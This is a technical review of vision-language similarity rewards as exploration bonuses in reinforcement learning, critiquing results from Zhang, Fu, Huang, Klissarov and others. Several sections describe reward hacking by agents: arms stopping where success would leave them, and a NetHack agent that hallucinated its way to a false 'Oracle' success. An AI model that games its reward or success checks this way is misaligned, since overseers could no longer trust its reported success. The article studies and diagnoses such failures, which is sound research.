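*Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) counts how many transitions between task stages a model orders correctly, instead of relying on visual inspection of curves. The test uses frames at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% task completion from six successful ManiSkill episodes. These cover five tasks: opening a cabinet drawer (two episodes), walking a four-legged robot to a target, pushing a cube, stacking one cube on another, and inserting a peg into a hole. This gives 24 frames and 18 forward transitions between stages. A model orders a transition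 correctly if its score rises by more than 0.001. A second measure, jump detection, compares only the first and last frames of each episode.

The texts describe finished states, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open". Zhang and colleagues had found that when the text was an instruction, such as "Open the drawer by pulling the handle", captioning models tended to repeat its wording when describing the untouched scene, which inflated the score at 0% completion.

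Their CLIP score has two parts:

Φ(s) = 0.7 · sim(image, goal text) − 0.3 · sim(image, initial image)

The second term penalizes resemblance to the first frame of the episode. They compared this score with a two-stage pipeline, in which Qwen2.5-VL, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, writes a caption and a small sentence encoder compares the caption with the goal text. They tried three caption prompts.

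| Method | Transitions ordered correctly | Jumps detected | Episodes rising at every stage | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with penalty | 13 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | about 5 ms |
| Captions, goal given in the prompt | 12 of 18 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | about 2 s |
| Captions, goal withheld | 12 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | about 2 s |
| Captions, completed actions only | 0 of 18 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | about 2 s |

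Zhang and colleagues' main result is 72% for CLIP against 67% for the best captions, or 13 of 18 transitions against 12. That difference is far too small to rank the methods. CLIP's score is also not very far from chance, since random guessing would get at least 13 of 18 right about one time in 20. The captions limited to completed actions failed because the prompt offered a fallback phrase, "No actions completed", and the model used it for every frame. When the prompt included the goal, the model often described progress that had not happened, such as a peg being partly inserted when it was lying on the table.

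Scoring a million steps one at a time would take CLIP about an hour and a half and the captioning pipeline about 23 days.

The penalty makes the jump test easy. The first frame has a similarity of 1 with itself, so almost any change in the picture reduces the penalty. If similarity to the first frame falls from 1 to 0.95, the score gains 0.015. Even if similarity to the goal text also fell by 0.01, the score would still rise by 0.008, eight times the threshold. Detecting all six jumps therefore shows mainly that the last picture differs from the first. The same advantage applies to the first transition in each episode, or six of the 18 transitions. The results don't include CLIP without the penalty, so it is unclear how much the goal text contributed.

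The range of similarity scores depended on the size of the moving object. It was wide for the drawer and the walking robot, which change a large part of the image, and narrow for cube stacking and peg insertion. The peg is about 2 cm thick and covers about 7 pixels once the image is reduced to CLIP's input size of 224 by 224. This version of CLIP divides the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so the whole peg can fit inside one patch.

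Zhang and colleagues describe the scores for the drawer and the walking robot as reliably monotonic, meaning that they rise at every stage. These two easy tasks account for three of the benchmark's six episodes, but scores rose at every stage in only two of the six. The score must therefore have stalled or fallen in at least one of the three easy episodes.

The spacing of the frames also inflates the scores. In a 200-step episode, successive frames in this test would be about 67 steps apart, but a bonus has to guide the agent from one step to the next. The average progress in a single step is about 67 times smaller than the progress between those frames, but the noise does not necessarily shrink with it.

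### Altered recordings and instructions

A successful episode contains only correct behaviour, so it can't show whether a model gives high scores to wrong behaviour. Huang and colleagues tested for this error by corrupting correct pairs of recordings and instructions from *Montezuma's Revenge*, Crafter and a MiniGrid task in which the agent visits objects in a given order. They had first fine-tuned their models on expert play, with about 80,000 training pairs each for Crafter and MiniGrid and about 300 for *Montezuma's Revenge*.

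They altered the pairs in four main ways:

- They played the recording backwards, so that an agent climbing down a ladder appeared to climb up it.
- They negated the instruction, turning "do" into "do not do".
- They joined two recordings and their two instructions, then swapped the order of either the recordings or the instructions.
- They joined two pairs in the same way, then cut one half from either the recording or the instruction.

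In all three environments, the altered pairs still received high similarity scores, even though Huang and colleagues had included similar altered pairs in the fine-tuning as examples of mismatches. They also reworded instructions without changing the meaning, in which case a high score is correct.

Some of the alterations are more relevant to a bonus than others. During training the instruction stays fixed and the behaviour varies, so a model that is insensitive to "not" does little harm unless the task description contains a negation. Reversed and reordered recordings are more worrying, because an agent can easily undo its own work or do things in the wrong order. One of the two reward models could not represent the order of events, because it receives only the latest frame.

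Some of the truncated pairs are poor evidence of error. If the recording shows the agent picking up a tool and the instruction is to pick up the tool and then fix a machine, the agent has done half the work and should get partial credit. If the recording shows both actions and the instruction is only to pick up the tool, a high score is arguably right, because the agent has followed the instruction unless the second action undid the first.

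### Asking a model which observation shows more progress

Cosine similarity is only one way to turn a pretrained model into a reward. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, compared it with three others: asking a model for a number, asking it to write a reward function as code, and asking it which of two observations shows more progress towards the goal. For the last of these, called AI feedback, they trained a separate reward function r on the answers, using the formula

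P(first shows more progress) = e^r(first) / (e^r(first) + e^r(second))

Unlike the tests above, this comparison involved training agents, with ten seeds and no reward from the environment. The domains were web pages, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and Meta-World. Similarity performed worst of the four methods, and only AI feedback produced useful rewards in every domain.

The result is only partial evidence against CLIP. Klissarov and colleagues took the vectors from Llama 3 for text observations and from PaliGemma for images. Both models are trained to generate text, whereas CLIP is trained to compare images with text, as the bonus requires. In the domains with text observations, the method compared text with text. The agents also had no task reward to correct their behavior.

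Klissarov and colleagues then measured how closely the AI-feedback reward followed value functions, which estimate the future return from each state. In three domains, the AI-feedback reward correlated more strongly with value functions from late in training than with early ones, and more strongly than the environment's own reward did. In Wordle, they could program a nearly optimal player, and the reward correlated almost perfectly with that player's values. A bonus that follows the value function closely would be a good potential for reward shaping. They did not report the same correlation for image-text similarity, so it is not established that AI feedback does better on this measure.

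AI feedback also depends on the model recognising what is in the picture. On the Meta-World task sweep-into, AI feedback led to a success rate of only 15%. PaliGemma also had high perplexity on correct captions of the scene, meaning that it assigned them low probability. Success rose substantially after fine-tuning on about 100 captioned images. Testing a model on a few captions would be an easy first check for a new environment, although this example comes from a single task.

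### What expert recordings leave out

High accuracy on recordings does not guarantee a good bonus. Huang and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on held-out pairs, counting a pair as a match if its similarity exceeded a threshold. For Crafter, about 1.5% of the pairs accepted by the better CLIP version were false positives (a precision of 0.985), but agents trained with its scores still performed poorly.

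The precision figure needs some caution because it doesn't match the reported F1 score, which usually combines precision and recall. With the reported recall of 0.970, that precision should give an F1 of 0.977, but the reported F1 is 0.854. This lower F1 would mean a precision of about 0.76, though a different method of averaging might explain the gap.

Even if the figure of 0.985 is correct, it applies only to the kinds of behaviour in the test set. An expert recording of a drawer being opened has no frames in which the gripper blocks the camera's view of the handle, or hangs in the air where the handle would be if the drawer were open. A learning agent produces such frames by accident and returns to them if they score well. Zhang and colleagues' penalty has this weakness. In their recordings, the robot has nearly always made progress when the scene no longer looks like the start, but an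 agent can also change the scene by knocking the cube off the table.

The largest overestimate also tends to grow with the number of frames. If a model's errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest overestimate would typically be about two standard deviations among 24 frames and nearly five among a million. Errors on similar frames are not independent, so the real figure for a million frames would be lower. However, the agent also searches for high scores instead of sampling frames at random, which could raise the figure.

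Expert recordings can also make a bonus look worse than it is. They test whether the score distinguishes successive stages of a good attempt, but an untrained agent first needs to distinguish a promising part of the workspace from a useless one. A score that fluctuates over the last few centimetres of a button press may still be higher near the button than at the far edge of the table. A recording of an expert going straight to the button can't show this difference because the expert never visits the far edge.

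## Training comparisons with raw similarity added to the task reward

The most direct test of a similarity bonus is to train the same agent with and without it. On ten simulated robot tasks, adding raw CLIP similarity to a sparse task reward barely changed average success, and adding similarity from LIV lowered it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, MiniGrid and Crafter, bonuses from fine-tuned models did no better than the task reward alone, and usually much worse. A few experiments found gains, mostly on reaching tasks, but either the gains were small or the experiments did not isolate the bonus.

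### Ten robot tasks

Fu and colleagues trained SAC agents on ten Meta-World tasks with sparse rewards for one million steps each, with five seeds per task. The agents received numerical readings of the scene instead of images, so the camera image affected only the bonus, which had a weight of 0.05. The goal stayed in one place throughout a run, but the agent was not told where. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent could complete the task at the end of training.

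| Task | Task reward alone | LIV similarity added | CLIP similarity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Open a window | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Reach a position | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Close a window | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Open a door | 50 | 0 | 60 |
| Open a drawer | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Press a button from above | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push a puck to a goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up and place a puck | 0 | 0 | 0 |
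| Insert a peg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 37.0 | 28.0 | 38 |

Agents trained on similarity alone failed at every task, including closing a drawer, which every agent with the task reward learned to do.

An exploration bonus should matter most on tasks where the task reward alone never leads to success. On the four such tasks, the two bonuses produced no successes in a combined 40 runs. At least two of the four were solvable in the same number of steps, since Fu and colleagues' corrected bonus succeeded at pressing the button in all five runs and at pushing the puck in four.

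Reaching is the only task on which both bonuses beat the task reward alone, and the text probably contributed little to that result. The instruction was "Reach a goal position", which gives no information about where the position is. Fu and colleagues also ran a control in which LIV's image and text vectors passed through small networks with random, fixed weights before the program computed their cosine. This should destroy most of the match between images and text, but agents trained this way also succeeded at reaching in 80% of runs. Over all ten tasks they averaged 24.0%, compared with 28.0% for the agents with intact LIV similarity, a difference of two runs in 50.

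The two models differed most on the door-opening task. No agent trained with the LIV bonus learned to open the door, and Fu and colleagues describe an arm that got stuck in a corner without touching the handle. With the CLIP bonus, three of the five agents succeeded. This is surprising because LIV, unlike CLIP, was built for robot control. Fu and colleagues conclude that a naively added bonus can do worse than no bonus, but their evidence for this comes from LIV. They compare the CLIP bonus only with a corrected version of it, and do not mention that the uncorrected bonus did about as well as the task reward alone.

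These percentages are also a poor measure of learning speed. All the agents with a task reward could close a drawer after a million steps, but some may have learned it much sooner than others.

### What five seeds can support

The simulator and the evaluation are deterministic, so each run either succeeds or fails, and the success rate over five runs must be a multiple of 20%. The 50% for opening a door with the task reward alone therefore can't come from five runs. If the correct figure is 40% or 60%, the task reward alone averages 36% or 38%. That is 18 or 19 successes in 50 runs, compared with 19 with CLIP and 14 with LIV.

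No single task gives reliable evidence for or against either bonus. With five runs per agent, a gap must be at least four runs to reach the usual 5% level in Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. The largest gap between an agent with a bonus and one without is two or three runs, for LIV on the door task. The improvement in reaching and the loss in opening a drawer are one run each.

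The averages are more informative because they pool 50 runs. The ten-task average for agents with CLIP similarity had a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points across the five seeds. If the other agents varied as much, the 9-point gap between LIV and the task reward alone is about 1.3 standard errors. LIV similarity may have hurt performance, but the difference could also be due to chance. For CLIP, a true effect of 10 points in either direction would be easy to miss.

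The baseline also depends on details of the task. When Fu and colleagues moved the goal to a new place in every episode, the task reward alone gave 49.8% success on average and 78% on the door task. They did not test plain LIV or CLIP similarity with moving goals.

### Step-by-step instructions in games and a grid world

Huang and colleagues tested longer tasks, each divided into steps by a written walkthrough, with a bonus that depended on how well the agent's behaviour matched the current step. For *Montezuma's Revenge* they wrote 97 instructions, such as "climb down the right ladder". In MiniGrid the agent had to touch at least three objects in order in a nine-room layout, and it received a reward of 1 only for completing the sequence. In Crafter the instructions led to mining a diamond.

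The agents were trained with PPO, another standard algorithm. Of the two similarity bonuses, Pixl2R scores only the latest frame, while ELLM- scores a stretch of recent frames. ELLM- is a variant of ELLM, in which a language model proposes the goals. Both bonuses used the fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so the comparison did not test an off-the-shelf model. It also included a novelty bonus, DEIR, alone and combined with each similarity bonus.

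| Agent | *Montezuma's Revenge* | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no bonus | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

Each score is the geometric mean of 1 + s over all steps of a task, minus 1, where s is the agent's success rate on a step. Both similarity bonuses, Pixl2R and ELLM-, scored below plain PPO in all three environments, even though the steps in *Montezuma's Revenge* and MiniGrid are the written instructions themselves, which should favour an agent that earns a bonus for following them. Pixl2R's score was half of PPO's in MiniGrid and 44% lower in Crafter, while ELLM-'s was 22% lower in MiniGrid and 36% lower in Crafter. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, their scores were 6% and under 1% lower, respectively.

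Adding DEIR improved both similarity agents in every environment, but compared with DEIR alone, the combinations scored only slightly higher in *Montezuma's Revenge* and much lower elsewhere. In MiniGrid, DEIR's score fell from 55.5 to 17.3 with Pixl2R and to 30.9 with ELLM-. DEIR with ELLM- still beat plain PPO, so an experimenter who hadn't run DEIR alone could have concluded that the similarity was helping.

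Some of these differences are more reliable than others. Huang and colleagues do not report the number of seeds, and they give spreads for the similarity agents but not for PPO or DEIR alone. In MiniGrid, ELLM- scored 19.4 ± 10.06, so its shortfall of 5.5 against PPO could easily be chance. Pixl2R's shortfall of 12.5 there is much larger than its spread of 2.43, and both shortfalls in Crafter are also large compared with their spreads. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the best gain over DEIR was 0.004, with a spread of 0.029. All the scores in that game come from agents that had barely begun to learn it, since they played for eight million frames and Huang and colleagues cite an estimate of about a billion for mastering it.

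The losses may also have causes other than errors in the similarity scores. In Crafter, Huang and colleagues found that a fixed list of instructions held the agent back, because survival requires it to react to events such as zombie attacks, which the instructions did not cover. Even a model that scored every instruction correctly might therefore have lowered the agent's score.

The rule for moving between instructions is another possible cause. In the published pseudocode, the program adds up the similarity for the current instruction and moves to the next when the total reaches a cap of 2.0. If similarity averages 0.25 per step, this takes eight steps, whether or not the agent has done anything useful. The agent could then receive bonuses for instructions far ahead of its position. Another passage describes earlier methods as giving a bonus only when similarity exceeds a threshold, which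 would slow the movement through the instructions.

### The same instructions with a perfect bonus

In a separate experiment in *Montezuma's Revenge*, Huang and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with a program that read the agent's position from the game. The program gave a bonus only when the agent reached the right places in the right order. The task covered three rooms and ended at a particular door. PPO alone never reached the door, but PPO with this bonus reached it in every run.

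This is good evidence that rewarding intermediate steps can solve an exploration problem that the task reward alone cannot. It does not show that a similarity score can do the same, because this program had access to the exact information that a similarity score is meant to estimate.

The agent solved the task faster with a novelty bonus. With Random Network Distillation and no instructions, it also always reached the door, and the area under its learning curve was 0.550 ± 0.066, against 0.287 ± 0.048 with the perfect instruction bonus. The novelty-seeking agent had found a shortcut by jumping straight to a rope, while the agent following instructions went down a ladder and across a conveyor belt. Combining the bonuses gave the largest area, 0.608 ± 0.073, but the gain over novelty alone is smaller than the spread of either result.

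Even without false positives, instructions can slow an agent down by keeping it on the expert's route. At least in this game, the possible gain from similarity also looks smaller when the agent already has a good novelty bonus.

### A more favourable comparison

*Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the task reward with RoboCLIP, which computes one similarity score for a whole episode. RoboCLIP did better on three of four tasks. On Meta-World's reaching task, success was 25 ± 5 with the task reward and 45 ± 5 with RoboCLIP. For a simulated hand opening a door, success rose from 60 ± 20 to 70 ± 20. A walking robot's return rose from 640 ± 74 to 695 ± 94, but the return of a one-legged robot learning to stand fell from 646 ± 161 to 589 ± 44.

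Only the gain in reaching is large compared with the spreads. It is 20 percentage points, the same as Fu and colleagues found on reaching. But the comparison is labelled only "Raw Reward" and "RoboCLIP", so it is unclear whether the similarity was added to the task reward or replaced it. The task rewards were probably not sparse, because the paper presents a sparse-reward test separately. In that test the agent received a reward every 64 steps, which is still far more feedback than a single reward for success.

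### Driving

The evidence from driving is mixed and harder to interpret. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents in the CARLA driving simulator, with three seeds for each reward. One agent received only a sparse task reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Staying parked earns the highest possible return, and the agent learned to barely move. On the test routes it averaged 0.45 km/h and never reached a destination. Agents in the usual sparse-reward problem have no such reason to stand still.

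Four agents with rewards based on CLIP similarity also failed on every test route, and each averaged less than 0.4 km/h. During training they had driven 53 to 130 metres per episode, compared with 14 metres for the agent with only the collision penalty. These distances varied greatly between seeds, and the advantage almost disappeared on the test routes. The paper describes the four rewards only in terms of similarity, so it is unclear whether these agents also received the penalty.

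Two more elaborate rewards did much better. VLM-RL, an earlier system from the same group, rewards similarity to a description of safe driving and penalises similarity to a description of danger. Its agents succeeded on 40% of test routes. DriveVLM-RL adds descriptions of current hazards, which a larger vision-language model writes during training, and its agents succeeded on 57% of routes.

DriveVLM-RL, however, uses its similarity score to set a target speed rather than as a plain bonus. The reward multiplies four terms, which measure how well the vehicle matches that speed, stays near the centre of the lane, points along the road and drives steadily. The last three come from the vehicle's state, so they could account for much of the improvement. A hand-designed reward without a vision-language model reached 50%, which is within the spread of DriveVLM-RL's result (57 ± 15).

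Huang, Sheng and colleagues also retrained both systems without the collision penalty. VLM-RL again succeeded on 40% of test routes, and DriveVLM-RL on 50%. The agent apparently learned to drive almost entirely from the rest of the reward, so these results provide little evidence about a small bonus added to a task reward that defines success. The improvement also depended on familiar roads. Averaged over four unfamiliar towns, VLM-RL succeeded on 6.8% of routes and DriveVLM-RL on 5.8%, compared with 14.3% for another hand-designed reward.

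### Comparing the designs

The largest losses occurred with the fine-tuned models of Huang and colleagues, rather than with off-the-shelf models. This does not show that fine-tuning is harmful, because their tasks, learning algorithm and reward rules all differed from those of Fu and colleagues. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, precision on held-out recordings was a poor predictor of agents' scores. Reported precision was highest in Crafter, at about 0.98, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 0.70 to 0.73 in MiniGrid, yet agents with either bonus scored more than a third below PPO in Crafter.

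The tasks also differed in length. An expert completes one of the Meta-World tasks in about 80 steps, and most of the tasks involve a single skill. The games and the grid world require many steps in the right order, which gives the bonus more chances to mislead the agent. That could explain the larger losses, but no experiment here varied task length alone.

Differences in the bonus weight are harder to assess. Huang and colleagues do not report theirs. Fu and colleagues used 0.05, which earlier looked high for a task that ends on success and pays 1. Their appendix adds a detail that changes this calculation. They subtracted 1 from the task reward at every step, so the agent received −1 until it succeeded. If success ends the episode, hovering is then better only when

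ρ > 1 / (γb)

With γ = 0.99 and a similarity b of 0.25, the limit is about 4.0, or 80 times the weight used in training. The limit is the same if the episode continues and the agent receives the success reward at every step, as long as the finished scene's similarity score is at least zero. Hovering was therefore probably not the best policy, and the low success rates with LIV need another explanation. More likely, the agents succeeded too rarely to learn from the task reward, which can happen even when the weight is below the limit.

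A different weight might have improved the plain bonus. Fu and colleagues varied the weight, ρ, in an ablation of their corrected method on two tasks. Large values usually did poorly, and small ones could make learning slower or less consistent. Fu and colleagues report no such search for plain LIV or CLIP similarity, and write that they did little tuning in general. Both groups were introducing a corrected bonus, so they had little reason to find the best settings for the uncorrected one.

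The choice of baseline matters as much as the weight on the bonus. Fu and colleagues found that adding raw CLIP similarity to the task reward performed about as well as the task reward alone, but they did not test a novelty bonus. In MiniGrid, the novelty bonus DEIR more than doubled PPO's score without any captions, instructions or expert recordings, so a similarity bonus that beat the task reward alone there could still be a poor choice.

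## Agents that follow the bonus instead of the task

An agent that never opens a door may have moved its arm at random for a million steps, or it may have learned to go to the wrong place. Both have a success rate of zero, but only the second suggests that the bonus misled the agent. A few groups have examined their agents' behavior.

### Robot arms that stop short

Fu and colleagues plotted the horizontal gripper paths of the trained agent and an expert policy in two Meta-World tasks. In the window task, the expert moved to the handle and pushed it to the left. The trained agent stopped close to the window without touching the handle. In the door task, the expert pulled the handle. The trained agent went to where the gripper would be after opening the door, again without touching the handle, and the door stayed shut.

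In the door task especially, the agent put its arm where a successful attempt would leave it but did not move the object. A score computed from a single image could easily reward this. Fu and colleagues blame the mismatch between the model's training images and the simulator's. The two stopping points probably scored well, but they do not report the similarity there.

These agents were trained on the sparse task reward plus similarity according to the figure's caption, but on similarity alone according to the paper's main text. The main text also calls the window task "window-close", while Fu and colleagues' project page calls it "window-open".

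The difference in reward hardly matters for the door. The agent never succeeded during training, so its task reward was the same at every step and did not distinguish between failed attempts of the same length. The difference matters more for the window. Some agents trained with the combined reward learned each of the window tasks, so a plotted path from that setup would have to come from an unsuccessful run, whereas every run with similarity alone failed.

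An appendix to the same paper has more direct evidence that unfinished attempts can score well. Fu and colleagues compared similarity scores for an expert, a random policy and a policy trained for only 100,000 steps, which could move the arm but never completed the task. The scores of the expert and the partly trained policy overlapped considerably. Around steps 40 and 80, some failed attempts scored about as high as the expert's finished scene, or higher. The random policy was a less useful comparison because its arm barely left the starting position.

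### Rewards for falling

Huang and colleagues recorded where their agents received similarity rewards during training. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the camera is fixed, so they could circle each rewarded location on a map of the room, with larger circles for larger rewards. The agent's goal was to take the key and leave the room, but it received rewards over large areas, including for falling off cliffs. They also saw agents settle on the easiest behaviour that earned a reward, such as moving in a certain direction, instead of actions that required good timing.

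Falling probably earns rewards because many instructions describe movement through the room, such as climbing down a ladder. A falling character also moves down, and a model that scores only the latest frame can't distinguish a fall from a climb.

The map shows that the model gave a bonus for falls, but it doesn't show that the bonus made the agent fall more often, since beginners fall off ledges in this game anyway. Testing that would require comparing how often the agent falls with and without the bonus.

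In MiniGrid and Crafter the view moves with the agent, so a map of screen positions would not be very informative. Huang and colleagues instead counted the steps between the rewarded state and the state that fulfilled the instruction. If the agent receives a reward at step 40 and reaches the goal at step 55, the offset is +15, which they count as a false positive. If the reward comes at step 60 instead, the offset is −5, which they count as a false negative.

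Both kinds of error occurred. MiniGrid had many negative offsets, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its abstract shapes, which look very different from the images CLIP was trained on. So the agents' poor results there may come partly from missing rewards.

The sign of the offset is a crude measure of harm. A reward one step early counts as a false positive, but it would probably help the agent. A reward five steps late still follows the correct behaviour, and a learning algorithm can often assign credit across that short a delay. A reward 200 steps early, for something unrelated to the instruction, is much more likely to mislead the agent.

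### Larger and smaller bonus weights

If an agent follows the bonus at the expense of the task, reducing the bonus weight ρ should help. The test of ρ mentioned earlier used two tasks, opening a drawer and pressing a button from above, with the goal in a new place each episode. Large values usually performed poorly, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the inaccurate similarity distracting the agent from the task reward. But small values could make learning slower or more variable.

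One would expect this pattern from a bonus that contains both useful guidance and errors. But the experiment used the corrected method, which fine-tunes the similarity score and adds a second agent trained on the task reward alone. The two agents share control of the arm until successes accumulate. Using raw similarity alone would mean more errors in the bonus and no second agent to find the first success, so the best weight could be quite different, or zero.

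Before the first success, the agent pursues the bonus however small its weight ρ is, but ρ can still affect learning by changing the scale of the reward. SAC also rewards the agent for keeping its actions random, and a smaller ρ makes the bonus weaker relative to that reward.

### Errors injected into a perfect reward

Trained models make false positives and false negatives together, so their results can't show which does more damage. Huang and colleagues therefore started from a simulated reward with no errors and added one kind at a time. In the false-negative version, they removed x% of the states that should earn a reward. In the false-positive version, the agent received every correct reward, plus a one-time reward of 0.1 at wrong locations covering x% of the map. The agent's final score fell further with false positives.

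The same x can produce errors of different sizes. Suppose a map has 1,000 locations and 10 correct subgoals worth 1 point each. At x = 10, the false-negative version removes one subgoal, or 1 point of reward. The false-positive version adds 100 rewards of 0.1, or 10 points, as much as all the correct subgoals combined. With these reward values, the totals match only if the map has ten times as many locations as subgoals. An agent will not visit every location, so it collects only part of the false reward, but the design still does not make the two errors equal.

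These false rewards also differ from hovering rewards because the agent receives each one only once, so it gains nothing more by staying still. If they were spread over enough of the map, they would resemble a novelty bonus. They must therefore do harm by drawing the agent away from the route.

In a related experiment, Huang and colleagues used the three-room task in *Montezuma's Revenge* that an agent with a perfect instruction bonus had solved in every run. They added two faulty versions of that bonus to an agent that also had a novelty bonus, Random Network Distillation. The first gave a small reward anywhere within a certain radius of the target, but still required the agent to complete the instructions in order. The second ignored the order, so the agent could earn rewards for late instructions without completing the early ones.

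| Bonuses | Area under learning curve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty only | 0.550 ± 0.066 | 100% |
| Novelty and perfect instructions | 0.608 ± 0.073 | 100% |
| Novelty and rewards near the target | 0.183 ± 0.187 | 73.3% |
| Novelty and rewards in any order | 0.051 ± 0.116 | 16.7% |

Both faulty bonuses did much worse than novelty alone. When the agent was rewarded for being near the target, it visited dead ends more often, including places where it fell, since a falling character could still be within the radius. Huang and colleagues note, however, that its movement map was not very different from that of the agent with perfect instructions. When the agent could earn the rewards in any order, it kept trying to follow the last instruction, "walk left to the door", although it needed a key to get through. Completing all the instructions would still have earned the highest total reward,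 but most of the time the agent never got far enough to learn this.

Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only the novelty bonus as the extreme case of false negatives, because it receives no instruction rewards. On that reading, withholding every correct reward reduced the area from 0.608 to 0.550, a difference smaller than either spread, while false positives ruined the agent's performance. They conclude that false positives are worse than false negatives.

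In the same experiment, false negatives look harmful without the novelty bonus. PPO alone had never reached the door, so withholding every correct reward reduced success from 100% to 0%. False negatives did little harm with the novelty bonus only because it gave the agent another way to explore. Huang and colleagues did not test the faulty bonuses without the novelty bonus, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two errors is worse for an agent that depends on the similarity score alone.

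### A NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal

An agent can also use a bonus to exploit a flaw in the task reward. The best example is *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), which trained agents to play NetHack with a bonus. The bonus scored game messages, such as "The door opens.", using the preferences of the language model Llama 2.

In one task, the agent had to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon. It received a reward of 50 on success and nothing otherwise. Agents with the task reward alone made no meaningful progress, while agents with both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time. (*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a later retelling, puts it at 40%.)

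When Klissarov and colleagues watched the successful agent, they found that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns before it met a yellow mold, a monster with a hallucinogenic corpse. It killed the mold, ate the corpse and began to hallucinate, which made monsters appear as other characters. It then stood beside a monster without attacking until the monster appeared as the Oracle. The success check tested only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent, so it recorded a success.

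A reader of D'Oro's account, *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, doubted that this could work. With about 385 monster types, the agent would need around 137 turns beside a monster for a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle, and a beginner would rarely survive that long. A lead author of the study checked and found that pressing Enter changed the hallucinated characters without advancing the game. The agent could therefore keep pressing Enter until the Oracle appeared, without giving the monster a chance to attack.

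Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because neither reward produced the behaviour by itself. An agent trained only on the bonus played cautiously and explored, much as a person might. An agent trained only on the task reward didn't learn the trick, mainly because it wasn't good enough at the game. An agent could already earn the task reward with a hallucinated Oracle, and the bonus gave it the skills to do so.

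The weights support this reading. Klissarov and colleagues multiplied the task reward by 10 and the bonus by 0.1, so a success was worth 500, while a message one standard deviation above average added 0.1 the first time it appeared. The agent was not giving up the task for the bonus, and reducing the bonus weight would have been the wrong fix.

When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt for Llama 2 without changing its meaning much, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. They also changed the task so that success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. The agent with both rewards could still solve it, though less often. This result is better evidence that the bonus helped exploration than the original 30%, because the agent could no longer succeed by hallucinating.

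The same paper reports a case closer to hovering. The bonus for a message is normally divided by the cube of the number of times it has appeared in the episode, so repeating a message endlessly gives a total of at most about 1.2 times the first bonus. Without this division, agents playing for score got stuck in endless loops. The language model rated messages about armour and weapons highly, but the agent lacked the actions needed to use them, so it kept trying.

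### Telling three failures apart

A low success rate can have at least three causes when an agent has both a task reward and a bonus:

- The agent never finds a success, so it learns only from the bonus.
- The agent finds successes, but hovering earns more.
- Success earns more and the agent does learn it, but false rewards delay this.

The door-opening agent never succeeded. In the three-room task, rewards near the target mostly delayed learning. Most attempts still succeeded, but the area under the curve fell by two thirds. None of the image-text experiments by Fu and colleagues or Huang and colleagues clearly shows an agent that learned to succeed and then stopped succeeding to collect the bonus, even though the limit on ρ proves that this can be the best policy.

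To distinguish these cases, an experimenter should record the task reward and the bonus separately. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained only on a vision-language model's predicted reward never completed a nut-assembly task, although the predicted reward rose during training. A plot of the predicted reward alone would have looked like successful learning.

| Quantity | No success found | Hovering earns more | Learning delayed |
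|---|---|---|---|
| Successes during training | None | Some, then fewer | Increasing, but later than without the bonus |
| Total bonus per episode | Rises, then levels off | Rises as successes become rarer | May rise early and fall later |
| Combined return | Only failed episodes to compare | Higher in failed episodes | Higher in successful episodes |

The count of successes has to include training episodes, not only separate evaluations. Fu and colleagues evaluated each agent using its average action, without the randomness it used in training. An agent that occasionally pressed the button by accident during training could score 0% in evaluation, so that score alone doesn't show whether the agent ever had a success to learn from.

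The combined return should include the discount and any constant that the experimenter adds to the reward. Take an agent that can succeed after 80 steps, with γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.05 and a similarity of 0.25 throughout. If success gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the successful attempt returns about 1.14 and hovering for ever returns 1.25, so the agent should hover. If the task reward is instead −1 at every step before success and 0 on success, as in Fu and colleagues' experiments, the successful attempt returns about −54 and hovering about −99. An agent that hovers under this second reward has not found the better policy, and the experimenter should help it reach a success before considering the size of the bonus.

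It also helps to count failed episodes that earn an unusually large bonus. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses metrics of this kind for multimodal models, including a "reward-oracle gap" and a "newly rewarded failure rate". For a robot, one could watch the highest-bonus failed episodes every few thousand steps. If they increasingly end in the same posture, the agent has probably found a posture it can hold to collect the bonus without completing the task.

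None of these records would have exposed the NetHack agent, because its task reward indicated success. Recording the dungeon level would have exposed it, since the agent was credited with meeting the Oracle while still on the first floor. In a drawer task, the corresponding check is how far the drawer has moved, measured by the simulator independently of both rewards.

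## Experiments with bonuses for pretraining and for semantic novelty

If the agent receives the similarity bonus only during pretraining, before the task reward starts, hovering near a goal in a posture that scores too high no longer competes with success. Another design ignores the task description and rewards the agent for images whose CLIP vectors differ from earlier ones. This discourages hovering because an arm that holds still keeps producing the same image. Both designs have done better in experiments than raw similarity usually has. However, the main study of pretraining with image-text rewards used a detailed task reward afterwards, so it did not test whether such pretraining helps with a sparse one.

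### After the bonus ends

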